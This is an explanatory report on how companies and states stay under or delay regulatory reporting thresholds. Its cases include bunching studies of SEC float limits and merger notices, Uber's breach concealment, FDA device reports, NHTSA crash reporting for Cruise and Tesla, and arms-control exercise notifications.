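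If companies with floats of up to $95 million did respond, Dharmapala's window, which ended at $83 million, was too narrow, and he would have fitted his curve to part of the gap above the limit as if it were normal. This might explain why he counted 151 extra observations below the limit but only about 56 missing above it, a result he found puzzling. When he based the curve on the years before 2003 and scaled it so that the two sides balanced, he found 107 on each side and a marginal reduction of about $0.8 million. Ewens and colleagues also use earlier years as their comparison, so that choice alone cannot explain their larger figure.

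The studies differ most over whether and how to convert the distance into a cost. Dharmapala declined to do so. If few companies bunch, the reason could be that the duty costs little or that holding down the float is expensive, and the count would look the same either way. Ewens and colleagues assume that companies hold down their float by replacing equity with debt, and they take the cost of carrying too much debt from earlier research. Dharmapala objects that these are strong assumptions. Near the limits, the 2022 version of their paper put the present value of the costs at 0.6% to 0.8% of firm value, while the published version put it at 1.2% to 1.8% of market value. Firm value includes debt, so the two ranges are not strictly comparable, but the difference is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

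The percentages are also large because they add up many years of costs. In the 2022 version, the median company had a float of $102 million and paid about $293,000 a year for all the duties together. Paying that amount every year forever, discounted at 7% a year, is equivalent to paying about $4.2 million today, or 4.1% of the float. A company might not notice the annual cost much, and the cost may not last forever. Ewens and colleagues found that regulatory costs had fallen back to their earlier share of earnings by 2018. Their figure of $122,000 a year at the $75 million limit is well below the $510,000 that the median company with a float between $75 million and $250 million reported in a survey, though the survey figure leaves out any benefits of compliance.

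The count is therefore the firmest finding, and the two studies largely agree on it. The limit led some companies to stay under it in its first years, perhaps 20 a year by Dharmapala's estimate. He suggests that the bunching may have faded because auditors and companies learned to comply more cheaply, or because companies worried less that the rules above the limit would become stricter. Companies also outgrow the limit. Ewens told Columbia Business School that manipulating a float takes time and energy and that "you're going to cross that threshold eventually". Once a company crosses, it keeps the duties until its float falls below $50 million, so it has little reason to stay just under $75 million again.

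### Companies that shrink and companies that only look smaller

A company can stay under a size limit by being smaller or by reporting that it is smaller, and counting the companies just below the limit doesn't distinguish the two. To tell them apart for the public float, researchers have looked at other parts of the accounts. Dharmapala summarises an earlier study which found that companies below the limit invested less, paid out more to shareholders, and published bad news in the quarter when the float is measured. Another study he summarises found that companies facing higher compliance costs classified more of their shares as belonging to insiders, which lowers the float without changing the company itself.

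Ewens and colleagues compared companies just above and just below each limit, in years when it applied and years when it did not. Those just below had more debt and paid out more. They also released more bad news in the second quarter, but not in the third. Their investment and operations had not changed. The two sets of results conflict on investment, but both fit Slemrod's ordering, in which people alter timing and accounts more readily than real activity.

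In France, many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including the duty to set up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen used French company records from 1995 to 2007, in which many firms have 49 employees and far fewer have 50. They estimated that the laws burden firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour would. They also estimated that France loses 3.4% of national income, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely, because productive firms stop hiring to stay below the cutoff.

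French economists, including Philippe Askenazy and Thomas Breda, later compared the headcounts that firms declare for tax with payroll records. The spike at 49 is much weaker in the payroll records, so many of the firms that declared 49 employees probably had more. A firm that employs 53 people and declares 49 has lost no output, so the estimate of the damage to the economy should be lower. But its workers have lost their works council, and a labour inspector would find evasion rather than the real decision to stay small assumed in the economic model.

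A second record, kept by someone with less reason to distort it, can separate the two explanations in other settings too. Kleven and Waseem compared the taxable income on Pakistani wage earners' returns with the wages their employers had reported, and estimated that about two thirds of the response was a real change in earnings. They also studied a notch created by Pakistan's rule that taxed a person as self-employed, at substantially higher rates, if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Too many people reported a share just below half and too few just above it, which suggests that they moved income from one category to the other. Bunching can therefore reveal reclassification when the boundary between the categories is a number.

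### Mergers too small to report

When lawmakers move a threshold, researchers can also study what happens to cases between the old and new thresholds. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies planning a merger above a certain size to notify the US antitrust agencies and wait, usually for 10 to 30 days, before completing it. Congress wanted to stop what lawyers called midnight mergers, in which rivals combined quietly, hoping their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. The agencies may also challenge smaller mergers, but they have to find out about them without this required notice.

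In 2001 Congress raised the main threshold from about $10 million to $50 million. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared deals that no longer required a notice with larger ones that still did. Within each group, he compared mergers between competitors, the main concern of antitrust law, with all other mergers. The other mergers control for the business cycle, so any difference that appears after 2001 probably comes from the new threshold.

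Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell almost to zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply, while the larger deals showed no such rise. Wollmann attributed nearly all of the increase to companies responding to the lighter scrutiny, which means that the duty to notify had been deterring mergers. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) gives 1,637 reported mergers and 169 investigations for 2020, but deterred mergers leave no record, so anyone judging the duty by those investigations alone would undervalue it.

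These companies lawfully used a coverage gap that Congress had created, so they did not evade the Act. It is less clear how much harm they did. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they had the same industry code, and Truth on the Market's *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* (2019) objected that companies with the same code are not necessarily in the same market. For example, two funeral homes in different states have the same code but no customers in common.

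Wollmann's later research on kidney dialysis addresses part of this objection, because patients need treatment near home, which makes the local markets easier to define. *How to Get Away with Merger*, a summary of the results in Microeconomic Insights, reports that exempt mergers almost entirely escaped enforcement, concentrated local markets and lowered the quality of care. Requiring a notice for every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have produced about $2 billion in benefits and cost about $10 million. Few industries are as local as dialysis, so this ratio would probably not hold for mergers in general.

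The 2019 study had another weakness, which Wollmann addressed in January 2023. He needed a merger's price to know whether it was exempt, and 59.7% of the roughly 123,000 deals in his database had no published price. Researchers had usually assumed that such deals were too small to matter. *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* tests this assumption. It finds that, among deals without a price, mergers between competitors also rose relative to other mergers after 2001, and that by 2011 the number of deals without a price had grown by nearly 50% relative to the number with one. Withholding the price may help a company with an exempt deal avoid attention, but it gives no secrecy to a company that must notify the agencies anyway.

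Wollmann also estimated the unannounced prices. US accounting rules make a listed company disclose how much cash it spent on acquisitions in the year. If it spent $40 million and made only one deal, the price was presumably $40 million. Most of the estimated prices were between about $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have required a notice under the original Act but not under the newer threshold.

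Evidence of bunching at the merger notification threshold comes from the drug industry. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2021) examined whether established firms buy innovative rivals to shut down their projects. They found that a drug project was less likely to continue after an acquisition if it overlapped with the buyer's own products, especially where the buyer faced little competition. They estimated that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were killer acquisitions, and that these were disproportionately common just below the threshold.

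Cunningham and colleagues, in slides from 2020, compared deals on either side of the threshold and also looked at what happened to the drugs, which gives stronger evidence than a count of prices alone. A buyer might settle on a price just under the threshold for many harmless reasons, such as saving the cost of a filing, but those reasons would not explain why projects that compete with the buyer's own drugs are ended more often in these deals. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), a summary of related research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that product prices and the share prices of the buyer's competitors both rose after stealth acquisitions. Investors apparently expected the whole industry to face less competition.

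The parties to a merger also have some control over how much of the price counts toward the reporting threshold. According to Wollmann, the Federal Trade Commission examined past acquisitions by the five largest US technology firms and found that many would have required a notice if the threshold had included debt, deferred pay and milestone payments. A buyer can therefore bring a deal under the threshold without paying less, by moving part of the price into forms the threshold excludes.

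### Where the counts mislead

Bunching estimates describe groups and cannot identify individuals. About one in eight of Dharmapala's 1,272 observations below the limit was there because of the limit, but the data don't show which ones. Some may even be companies that meant to cross it. One study he cites found that small companies gained about 4% in value relative to others when they were temporarily exempted from the auditor rules. If investors similarly mark down a company that loses the exemption, one aiming slightly above $75 million could have ended up slightly below. For a crime such as structuring, investigators can use a bunching estimate to decide where to look, but not to prove one person's purpose.

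Splitting is harder to measure than shrinking because the formula assumes that each avoider moves one case a short way down. The restaurant owner who divides $27,000 into three deposits removes one case from far above the $10,000 threshold and adds three at $9,000. The excess below the threshold is three times the number of cases missing above it, and the missing cases are spread over too wide a range of sums to leave a visible gap. If she makes nine deposits of $3,000 instead, nothing unusual appears near $10,000. A fall in bunching may therefore mean that fewer people are splitting their deposits, or that they have learned to use smaller pieces.

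Round numbers complicate these counts because lawmakers tend to set cutoffs at them and people tend to report them anyway. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported incomes in even thousands of rupees, and their returns show a spike at 250,000, where no tax rate changed. Since the notches were also at round numbers, anyone using a simple count would have attributed some of this rounding to the tax. Kleven and Waseem accounted for it by measuring the spikes at similar round numbers without a notch, and by separately analysing people who did not round. Cash reports have the same problem. A deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report, and the customer may have chosen that amount to avoid one or because it is round.

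All these studies also needed records from both sides of the threshold. Tax returns provide them because people file whether they are above or below a notch, and listed companies publish their float whatever its size. An incident reporting rule normally produces records only above the threshold. The regulator can see that few reports arrive from just above it, but the firms that did not have to report hold the records that would show a pile of cases just below. Without those records, the regulator cannot distinguish a safe industry from one that keeps its incidents just below the threshold.

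Even complete records are of little use when there are few events. In the worked example, the curve predicted 80 companies in the two bins below the threshold. Chance would typically move such a count by about √80, or 9, so an excess of 35 is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the curve had predicted 4 companies, the same proportional excess would be fewer than 2 extra companies, and chance would typically move the count by 2. To distinguish an excess of 12%, roughly what Dharmapala found, from ordinary variation, a researcher needs about 280 expected cases near the threshold, and more to allow for uncertainty in the curve. Dharmapala had 1,121, and still described his dataset as small for this purpose.

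Serious AI incidents are far too rare for this method. If ten a year fell close to a reporting threshold, collecting 280 would take 28 years, and the threshold would have to stay the same throughout. Columbia Business School also notes that the method does not work for new regulations, which have no history of behaviour to measure. A regulator who suspects that AI developers are keeping incidents under a threshold will have to examine the incidents one by one.

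## Relabelling and delaying incident reports: data breaches, medical devices, hospitals and vehicles

A bank customer can avoid a report by planning deposits in advance, but a company that has already lost its customers' data or crashed a car cannot change the size of the event. It can still decide what to call the event, and it usually keeps the only record of when it found out. These decisions leave traces in contracts, emails and databases, so courts and regulators can sometimes work out why a particular report never arrived. The known cases range from concealment that a jury found deliberate to coding habits that may be nobody's fault.

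### Uber's hackers become researchers

Judge Margaret McKeown (2025), in *USA v. Sullivan*, recounts how hackers broke into Uber's private account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, in October 2016. They found log-in keys there and used them to download the unencrypted names and driving licence numbers of some 600,000 people from Uber's cloud storage. Most US states required a company to notify people when an intruder took data of this kind, and California also required a copy of the notice if the breach affected more than 500 of its residents. Uber could not realistically have split 600,000 records into groups of 500 to avoid California's threshold, but the laws applied only if someone had acquired the data without authorisation.

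Uber's chief security officer, Joseph Sullivan, and a group of staff tracked down the hackers and pressed them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the hack as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which paid outsiders to find and disclose security flaws, and left out that the hackers had downloaded data. Uber paid them $100,000, ten times the programme's usual maximum, and they agreed to delete the data.

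Uber also had a more immediate reason to report, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating the company over a similar 2014 breach. Sullivan had testified to the FTC about how Uber encrypted data. Nobody at Uber told the FTC about the new breach, and Sullivan approved further statements that the stored data was encrypted. When Uber hired a new chief executive in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had downloaded nothing. The chief executive learned the truth, fired Sullivan and made the breach public, more than a year after it happened.

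In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision, which means knowing about a felony and concealing it. The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* reports that a judge sentenced him to three years' probation in 2023 and that the breach affected 57 million customers. Uber paid the states $148 million in 2018 to settle their claims.

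On appeal, Sullivan argued that the agreement had authorised the hackers' access retroactively, so there was no felony for him to conceal. McKeown rejected this because the computer crime law requires a person to have authorisation at the moment of access. She reasoned that if companies could grant authorisation afterwards, they could also withdraw it afterwards from an honest researcher, and hackers could demand retroactive authorisation as part of a ransom.

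Sullivan also argued that he at least believed the agreement made the hack lawful. The court pointed out that an agreement meant for that purpose would have described the incident accurately. A year later, he still called the hackers "unauthorized" in an email. A false label can therefore be better evidence of purpose than a series of $9,000 deposits.

Sullivan also argued that the jury might have convicted him for withholding information that he personally had no duty to disclose. Uber did have that duty, and a person who wilfully causes a company to break its duty can be guilty of the offence. The court found that the jury could not realistically have convicted him without also finding that he had done this, so any mistake in the jury instructions made no difference. It upheld both convictions in March 2025, and in November it amended its opinion and refused a rehearing. In March 2026 Sullivan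 asked the Supreme Court to decide whether juries in such cases must separately find a connection between the defendant's conduct and the agency's proceeding.

Uber is the clearest case of proven intent in this field, but neither conviction was for missing a state notification deadline. The obstruction charge depended on the FTC's investigation, which happened to be open when the hackers struck. The ruling also leaves companies some freedom to choose labels in advance, because the judges did not decide whether a bug bounty programme can authorise qualified researchers before they enter a system. If it can, a researcher who follows the published terms and sees customer data may not have committed a breach, and a company that writes generous terms will have fewer breaches to report.

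### Hospital returns recorded as observation

Hospitals make a similar choice of label every day, usually without forging an agreement or misleading an investigator. A patient who returns to hospital may be admitted as an inpatient or kept under observation, which Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, treats as outpatient care. Patients in either category may be in the same ward and receive much the same treatment. OSHA's injury rule also distinguishes inpatient admission from observation.

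Since October 2012 Medicare has cut its payments to hospitals where too many patients return as inpatients within 30 days of discharge. The programme began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and the largest possible cut rose from 1% of a hospital's basic payments to 3%. An observation stay does not count as a readmission, so hospitals have a reason to classify a returning patient's stay as observation. Although this rule governs payment rather than incident reporting, it creates the same incentive to relabel.

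Zuckerman and colleagues (2016), in *Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, examined Medicare records from 3,387 hospitals. They compared the conditions that could bring a penalty with other conditions:

| Share of patients returning within 30 days | 2007 | 2015 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmitted, penalised conditions | 21.5% | 17.8% | −3.7 |
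| Readmitted, other conditions | 15.3% | 13.1% | −2.2 |
| Observation, penalised conditions | 2.6% | 4.7% | +2.1 |
| Observation, other conditions | 2.5% | 4.2% | +1.7 |

Readmissions fell 1.5 points more for penalised conditions than for conditions that carried no penalty, while observation stays rose only 0.4 points more. If every extra observation stay were a disguised readmission, relabelling prompted by the penalties would account for about a quarter of the extra fall. For the penalised conditions alone, the same assumption would attribute 2.1 points of the 3.7-point fall, or more than half, to relabelling, but observation stays rose almost as much for conditions without a penalty.

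Zuckerman and colleagues also checked individual hospitals. If hospitals were moving patients from readmission to observation, those with the largest increases in observation should have had the largest falls in readmissions. They found no significant link once the programme had begun, and concluded that observation stays did not explain the fall. Hospitals also had another reason to use observation more: Medicare's auditors were refusing to pay for short inpatient stays they thought unnecessary.

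In a BMJ study of hospital revisits, Wadhera and colleagues (2019) counted emergency department visits and observation stays together with readmissions. For the penalised conditions, total returns rose between 2012 and 2015 even though readmissions fell, so a regulator who counted only readmissions would have missed the increase. Some patients who would once have been readmitted may have received suitable care without being admitted, and others may have needed an admission they did not get. The total does not show how many patients were in each group, so it remains unclear how much patients gained.

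A different change in the records probably mattered more. Medicare adjusts each hospital's readmission rate for how ill its patients are, and around 2011 new electronic billing standards allowed hospitals to list many more diagnoses for each patient. Patients then looked sicker on paper, so the same number of readmissions produced a lower adjusted rate. *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions Have Been Overstated* (Ody et al., 2019) attributed about half of the apparent improvement in penalised conditions to this change, which could happen without any hospital mislabelling patients. The readmission figures show that labels can affect an official count, but they don't show intent, and the best test for deliberate switching to observation found little sign of it.

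### Deaths filed as malfunctions, and reports filed late

Medical device reports can be both mislabelled and late. A US manufacturer must report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that would be likely to do so if it happened again. The manufacturer normally has 30 calendar days from becoming aware of the event to report it, and must classify it as a death, an injury or a malfunction. The FDA routinely reviews reports classified as deaths, so a death reported as an injury or malfunction may receive less attention.

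Lalani and colleagues (2021), in *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death*, searched the reports' written descriptions for words that suggest a patient died. Their program flagged 290,141 reports filed between the end of 1991 and April 2020. Filers had classified about 52% of these as deaths. From samples, the researchers estimated that 23% of the rest, or about 31,552 reports, also described a patient's death. On these figures, roughly one in six of the reports that described a death had a less serious classification or none.

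A manufacturer might report a death as a "malfunction" to attract less scrutiny, or because it is unsure what killed the patient. Heart pumps and dialysis products, which were common among the misfiled reports, treat people who are already very ill, so the cause of death can be unclear. But the rule calls for the death category if the device may have contributed, so filing such a case as a malfunction may break the rule even when nobody meant to hide the death. The written description usually stated that the patient had died, which is some evidence against deliberate concealment.

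Mislabelling can also overstate harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examines FDA reports on devices that use machine learning. About 91% of the reports were classified as malfunctions and only two, or 0.21%, as deaths. Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose monitor, and both reports described the death as unrelated to the device. Under the FDA's definition, neither belonged in the death category, so a regulator relying on the labels would have wrongly counted two device-related deaths.

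The dates are easier to check. Everhart and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, published in the BMJ, analysed 4,432,548 reports from September 2019 to December 2022. They compared the date on which each manufacturer recorded learning of the event with the date on which the FDA received the report:

| Time from notice to report | Reports | Share |
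|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 days | 3,146,957 | 71.0% |
| 31 to 180 days | 197,606 | 4.5% |
| More than 180 days | 402,891 | 9.1% |
| Date missing or invalid | 685,094 | 15.5% |

About 13.5% of all reports were definitely late, and two thirds of those were more than five months past the deadline. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late. If every report without a usable date was also late, the overall share would be 29%. When manufacturers leave out the date, for whatever reason, it is impossible to tell whether they met the deadline.

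Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. General confusion about the rule is an unlikely explanation, since thousands of other manufacturers had the same deadline. A firm might have a backlog of complaints, or it might learn from an internal review that it had wrongly judged a whole class of events not reportable, and then file them all at once. Either would suggest negligence, or at least a poor system for sorting complaints, and the counts alone cannot prove anything worse.

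The method is also better at catching careless firms than dishonest ones, because the manufacturer supplies the date it learned of the event. A firm that wanted to hide a delay could enter a later date, and its report would appear in the table as on time. The late reports that Everhart and colleagues found came from firms whose own dates showed the delay.

### The crash-reporting order for automated vehicles

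The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has tried to give companies less control over when they are considered to know about a crash. Since 2021 it has required named carmakers and operators to report crashes that involve automated driving. The current rule, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and treats automated driving systems differently from Level 2 systems. An automated driving system can do all the driving, at least in some conditions, as a robotaxi does. A Level 2 system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but a human driver must stay fully attentive.

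| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, someone taken to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployed, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, probably more than $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
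| Only property damage, $1,000 or less, and the automated vehicle was alone or struck another vehicle or an object | Monthly report | No report |
| Other property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | No report |

The $1,000 threshold matters mainly when another vehicle bumps into a robotaxi. The robotaxi's operator then has to judge whether the damage can be "reasonably expected" to cost more than $1,000, which leaves some room for an estimate low enough to avoid reporting. When a robotaxi scrapes a parked car, the operator must report the crash however cheap the repair, so it gains nothing by estimating the damage at $900.

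The date of notice matters more for the monthly reports, which are due on the 15th of the month after the company receives notice. A company that learns of a minor crash on 31 July must report it by 15 August. Moving the notice to 1 August would extend the deadline by 31 days, to 15 September.

Other provisions block more obvious ways to avoid reporting. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so it still counts if the system hands control back to the driver just before the collision. It also counts if an attempt to switch the system on failed in that period. NHTSA defines notice broadly to include vehicle data, media reports, customer complaints and lawsuits, and a company has notice of a crash or an injury even if it has not verified the facts. A company that lacks some of the details must send what it has by the deadline and correct important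 fields later.

The 2025 amendment relaxed the rule by replacing a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes with the five-day one, adding the $1,000 threshold, and ending the requirement to report Level 2 crashes in which the only listed result was a towed vehicle. The law firm Sidley's summary, *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, calls the overall easing significant but notes that the basic structure is unchanged. A carmaker that no longer reports tow-only Level 2 crashes is relying on a coverage gap that the regulator created to reduce the reporting burden.

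The order lasts three years from its issue in April 2025, and NHTSA cited it as the current version in a 2026 filing about its paperwork requirements. The agency has announced that it plans to put the crash reporting duty into a permanent regulation, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*.

### What Cruise left out

In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, causing serious injuries.

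The crash was far above every trigger in the order, and Cruise reported it. In its early written reports to NHTSA, Cruise wrote that another driver caused the collision and that the robotaxi braked, but left out the dragging, the part of the crash for which the robotaxi's software was most clearly responsible. A report can meet the deadline and still hide what the regulator most needs to know. Counting late or missing reports would not have revealed this omission.

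California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation later that month. In 2024 Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, $112,500 to the state's utilities commission and a $500,000 criminal fine. The criminal fine was part of a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, which charged the company with providing a false record to influence a federal investigation.

Two accounts of the company's intent differ. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that employees had set out to mislead regulators. Staff had tried to show officials a video of the crash and relied on it to convey what happened, but poor internet connections sometimes prevented the officials from seeing it clearly. The firm blamed bad judgement, poor leadership and a hostile attitude to regulators. Even on this account,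 staff who knew about the dragging left it out of written reports they sent.

In the later agreement, Cruise accepted responsibility for a false report. This is stronger evidence than a finding by a firm Cruise had chosen and paid, although companies also settle to avoid a trial. Cruise left out a fact that it knew and had a duty to report, but no jury decided what any employee had intended. The case therefore falls between Uber's, where a jury found a corrupt purpose, and the misfiled device reports, where the evidence of purpose is weak.

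The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company spending billions on robotaxis. The permit suspensions did far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. In the earlier model of when splitting is worthwhile, F should include losses from suspensions like these as well as the official penalty, because a company that considers only the fines may badly underestimate what it could lose by filing a misleading report.

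### Tesla's late reports

On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into delays in Tesla's crash reports (*Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers*, NHTSA, 2025), which it announced two days later. Shepardson (2025) reported in *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* that the agency had found numerous reports submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash.

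Tesla told the regulator that the delays were caused by a fault in its data collection, which it had since fixed. NHTSA (2025) noted in its opening notice that Tesla had submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. A batch is consistent with Tesla's explanation, because a company that repairs a faulty system may find a backlog of crashes all at once. It is also consistent with a company having known about the crashes for months and decided to file them together. Determining which happened requires the date Tesla received notice of each crash, which cannot be worked out from the crash date and report date.

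In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter of 25 September, NHTSA listed about 120 possibly late reports and asked when Tesla first had notice of each. For crashes where Tesla had given its source as "Internal Data Process Review", the agency asked what every employee involved had done to discover them and when the first employee heard about them. It also asked about faulty communication modules in the vehicles, which might have prevented crash data from reaching Tesla.

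The answers could lead to different conclusions for different crashes. If a car's module failed and nobody else told Tesla about the crash, Tesla had no notice and the reporting period had not started. If the data reached Tesla's servers but its software failed to flag the crash, the regulator has a good argument that the period had started, because the order defines notice as information received from any source and in any form. Tesla might reply that unread data in a huge database is not yet information "about an incident". Such a delay would look like negligence if Tesla ignored signs of the fault, and more like honest error if it repaired the system as soon as anyone could have noticed the fault. Only evidence that staff knew about particular crashes and held back the reports would show intent, and the regulator has not accused Tesla of that.

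NHTSA was also concerned about crashes that Tesla might never have reported. In the September letter it asked for a list of crashes alleged in customer claims but missing from the reports. In a revised letter on 10 October, it dropped the request for a full list and instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that the company's own vehicle data doesn't support. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the company blamed on a drunk driver.

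The order leaves some legal doubt because its rule about unverified facts expressly covers a crash or a death but is less explicit about a claim that the driving system was engaged, which must also be true before a crash is reportable. Tesla could argue that its vehicle data is conclusive. The regulator could reply that a company should not be able to reject an allegation using records only it can see, especially when some of those records were failing to arrive.

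Tesla's penalty might stop growing after a certain length of delay. The maximum is $27,874 per violation per day, so one report that is 180 days late could cost about $5 million. But the total for a related series of violations cannot exceed $139,356,994, which is about 5,000 days' worth of penalties at that rate. If the regulator treated 120 late reports as one series, the total would reach that limit once each report was about six weeks late.

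Tesla had until 6 November 2025 to answer, and the revised letter moved the deadline to 21 November. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), written for a separate Tesla investigation, shows that the deadline had since moved to 16 January 2026. In its request for that extension, Tesla complained that it had to answer three large sets of questions in short succession. No penalty or decision to close the inquiry is known, so the cause of the late reports remains unresolved.

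Even if all the reports arrived on time, the public would have trouble judging them, because the regulator allows companies to claim confidentiality for the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions its system was designed for. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, reports that Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 crash reports and withholds the written account in 99.9% of its own. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla's large share of reports may simply reflect how many miles its customers drive with these systems on.

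The regulator still receives the full account when it is withheld from the public, but withholding it removes an outside check. Lambert's site, Electrek, now tries to identify fatal crashes by matching the remaining details, such as the city, vehicle and time, with local news. Reporters working this way might also find a fatal crash that has no matching report. The regulator could otherwise learn about such a crash only from Tesla or a complaint.

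### When the clock starts

A reporting clock can start when the event happens, when the company becomes aware of it, or when the company decides it is serious. The starting point can matter more than the number of days allowed. Suppose a car crashes on day 0 and its data reaches the manufacturer's server on day 10. An employee first reads the data on day 40, and a committee decides on day 70 that the crash was serious. The manufacturer has five days to report and does so on day 75. The last column applies the maximum daily penalty for vehicle reports.

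| The clock starts when | Report due | Days late | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crash happens | Day 5 | 70 | $1.95 million |
| The data arrives | Day 15 | 60 | $1.67 million |
| An employee reads it | Day 45 | 30 | $0.84 million |
| The committee finds it serious | Day 75 | 0 | None |

A company can do little to delay a reporting deadline that runs from the event, because police records, witnesses or the car's own data can establish when the event happened. Banks have such a deadline for cash reports, which is fair because a teller is present when the cash arrives. It would be much less fair to a company that discovers a hack six months later, since the report would be overdue before anyone knew about the hack. A regulator would have to excuse many such companies, and would need to ask when each one found out.

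Most incident-reporting deadlines run from when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, but the rules differ in whose awareness counts. For an ordinary device report, the FDA's 30 days start when any employee of the manufacturer, however junior, becomes aware of a reportable event. OSHA's 24 hours can start when an employer's agent learns of the incident. Under these rules, companies can't delay the deadline by keeping bad news from senior staff. The rules are less effective against companies that never look for incidents or whose systems for finding them don't work. US health privacy law also treats a breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known about it with reasonable diligence. This lets a regulator penalise a company for failing to look, but the regulator must first show what a diligent company would have found.

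Companies can delay a report most easily when the deadline runs from their own finding that an incident is serious. They control both the investigation and when they reach a conclusion, so they can delay the report by asking for one more analysis. The FDA sets this kind of deadline for its most urgent device reports, which are due five working days after the manufacturer becomes aware that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. For these reports, the person who becomes aware must have management or supervisory duties, or responsibility for regulatory matters. The Securities and Exchange Commission similarly gives listed companies four business days from deciding that a cyber incident is material, though it also forbids unreasonable delay in deciding.

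Such clocks, which start only after a finding, produce fewer and better reports. A company that must report every unverified allegation within days will send the regulator many false alarms and reports with half the facts missing. Developers of AI systems, whose new reporting duties also come with deadlines, may need weeks to work out whether a strange output was a harmless fault or a sign of something dangerous.

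The risk is greatest when the company decides both how to classify an incident and when the reporting period starts. Uber's staff knew within weeks that outsiders had taken the data, so a reporting period that began with awareness would have been running while they drafted the agreement. If the period began only when the company classified the hack as a serious breach, it might never have started, because Uber's own records described the hack as research.

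## How states stay under notification thresholds in arms control and nuclear safeguards

No court can punish a state for keeping a military exercise just under a notification threshold, and the state can usually withdraw from the agreement that sets the threshold. It doesn't face the prison term that a bank customer risks by splitting deposits, or the fine that a carmaker risks by reporting crashes late. In the earlier model of when splitting is worthwhile, the penalty F therefore depends on how other governments choose to respond, such as by protesting or withholding their own information. The chance of detection p may be high, since satellites can photograph tanks on railway wagons, but detection deters little if other governments don't respond.

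### Military exercises under the Vienna Document

In the Vienna Document, the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) promise to tell one another about their forces and exercises, so that nobody mistakes an exercise for an attack or uses it to conceal one. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) calls it "politically binding", meaning that governments have committed to it but it is not a treaty. The idea goes back to the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which, according to the OSCE, called for advance notice of exercises with 25,000 or more troops.

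The thresholds are now lower. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023), a state must give 42 days' notice of an activity that at any time involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy guns and rocket launchers. It must also invite foreign observers if the activity involves at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, or reaches the same limits for armoured combat vehicles or heavy guns and rocket launchers. A state with something to hide will mind the observers more than the notice, since they can watch what its troops are rehearsing.

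The Vienna Document's notification thresholds apply to each activity under a single "operational command". *Zapad 2021 and Russia's Potential for Warfighting* (Norberg and Simpson, 2021) points out that this term doesn't specify a level of command, so an army could treat one large exercise as several, each under its own general. The rules also cover mainly ground forces and don't apply east of the Urals, where most of Russia's territory lies.

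Exercises that begin without warning to the troops are exempt from the 42-day advance notice. The state must give notice when the troops start, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. The exemption has a legitimate purpose, because a commander can't test whether a garrison is ready to move at once if the test is announced six weeks earlier. When Russia revived these readiness checks in 2013, its units at first performed poorly. Its chief of staff later claimed four to six large checks a year from 2014 to 2017, and NATO (2017) put the biggest at about 150,000 troops. Norberg and Simpson add that Russia often described the assembly of forces before its main annual exercise as a surprise inspection.

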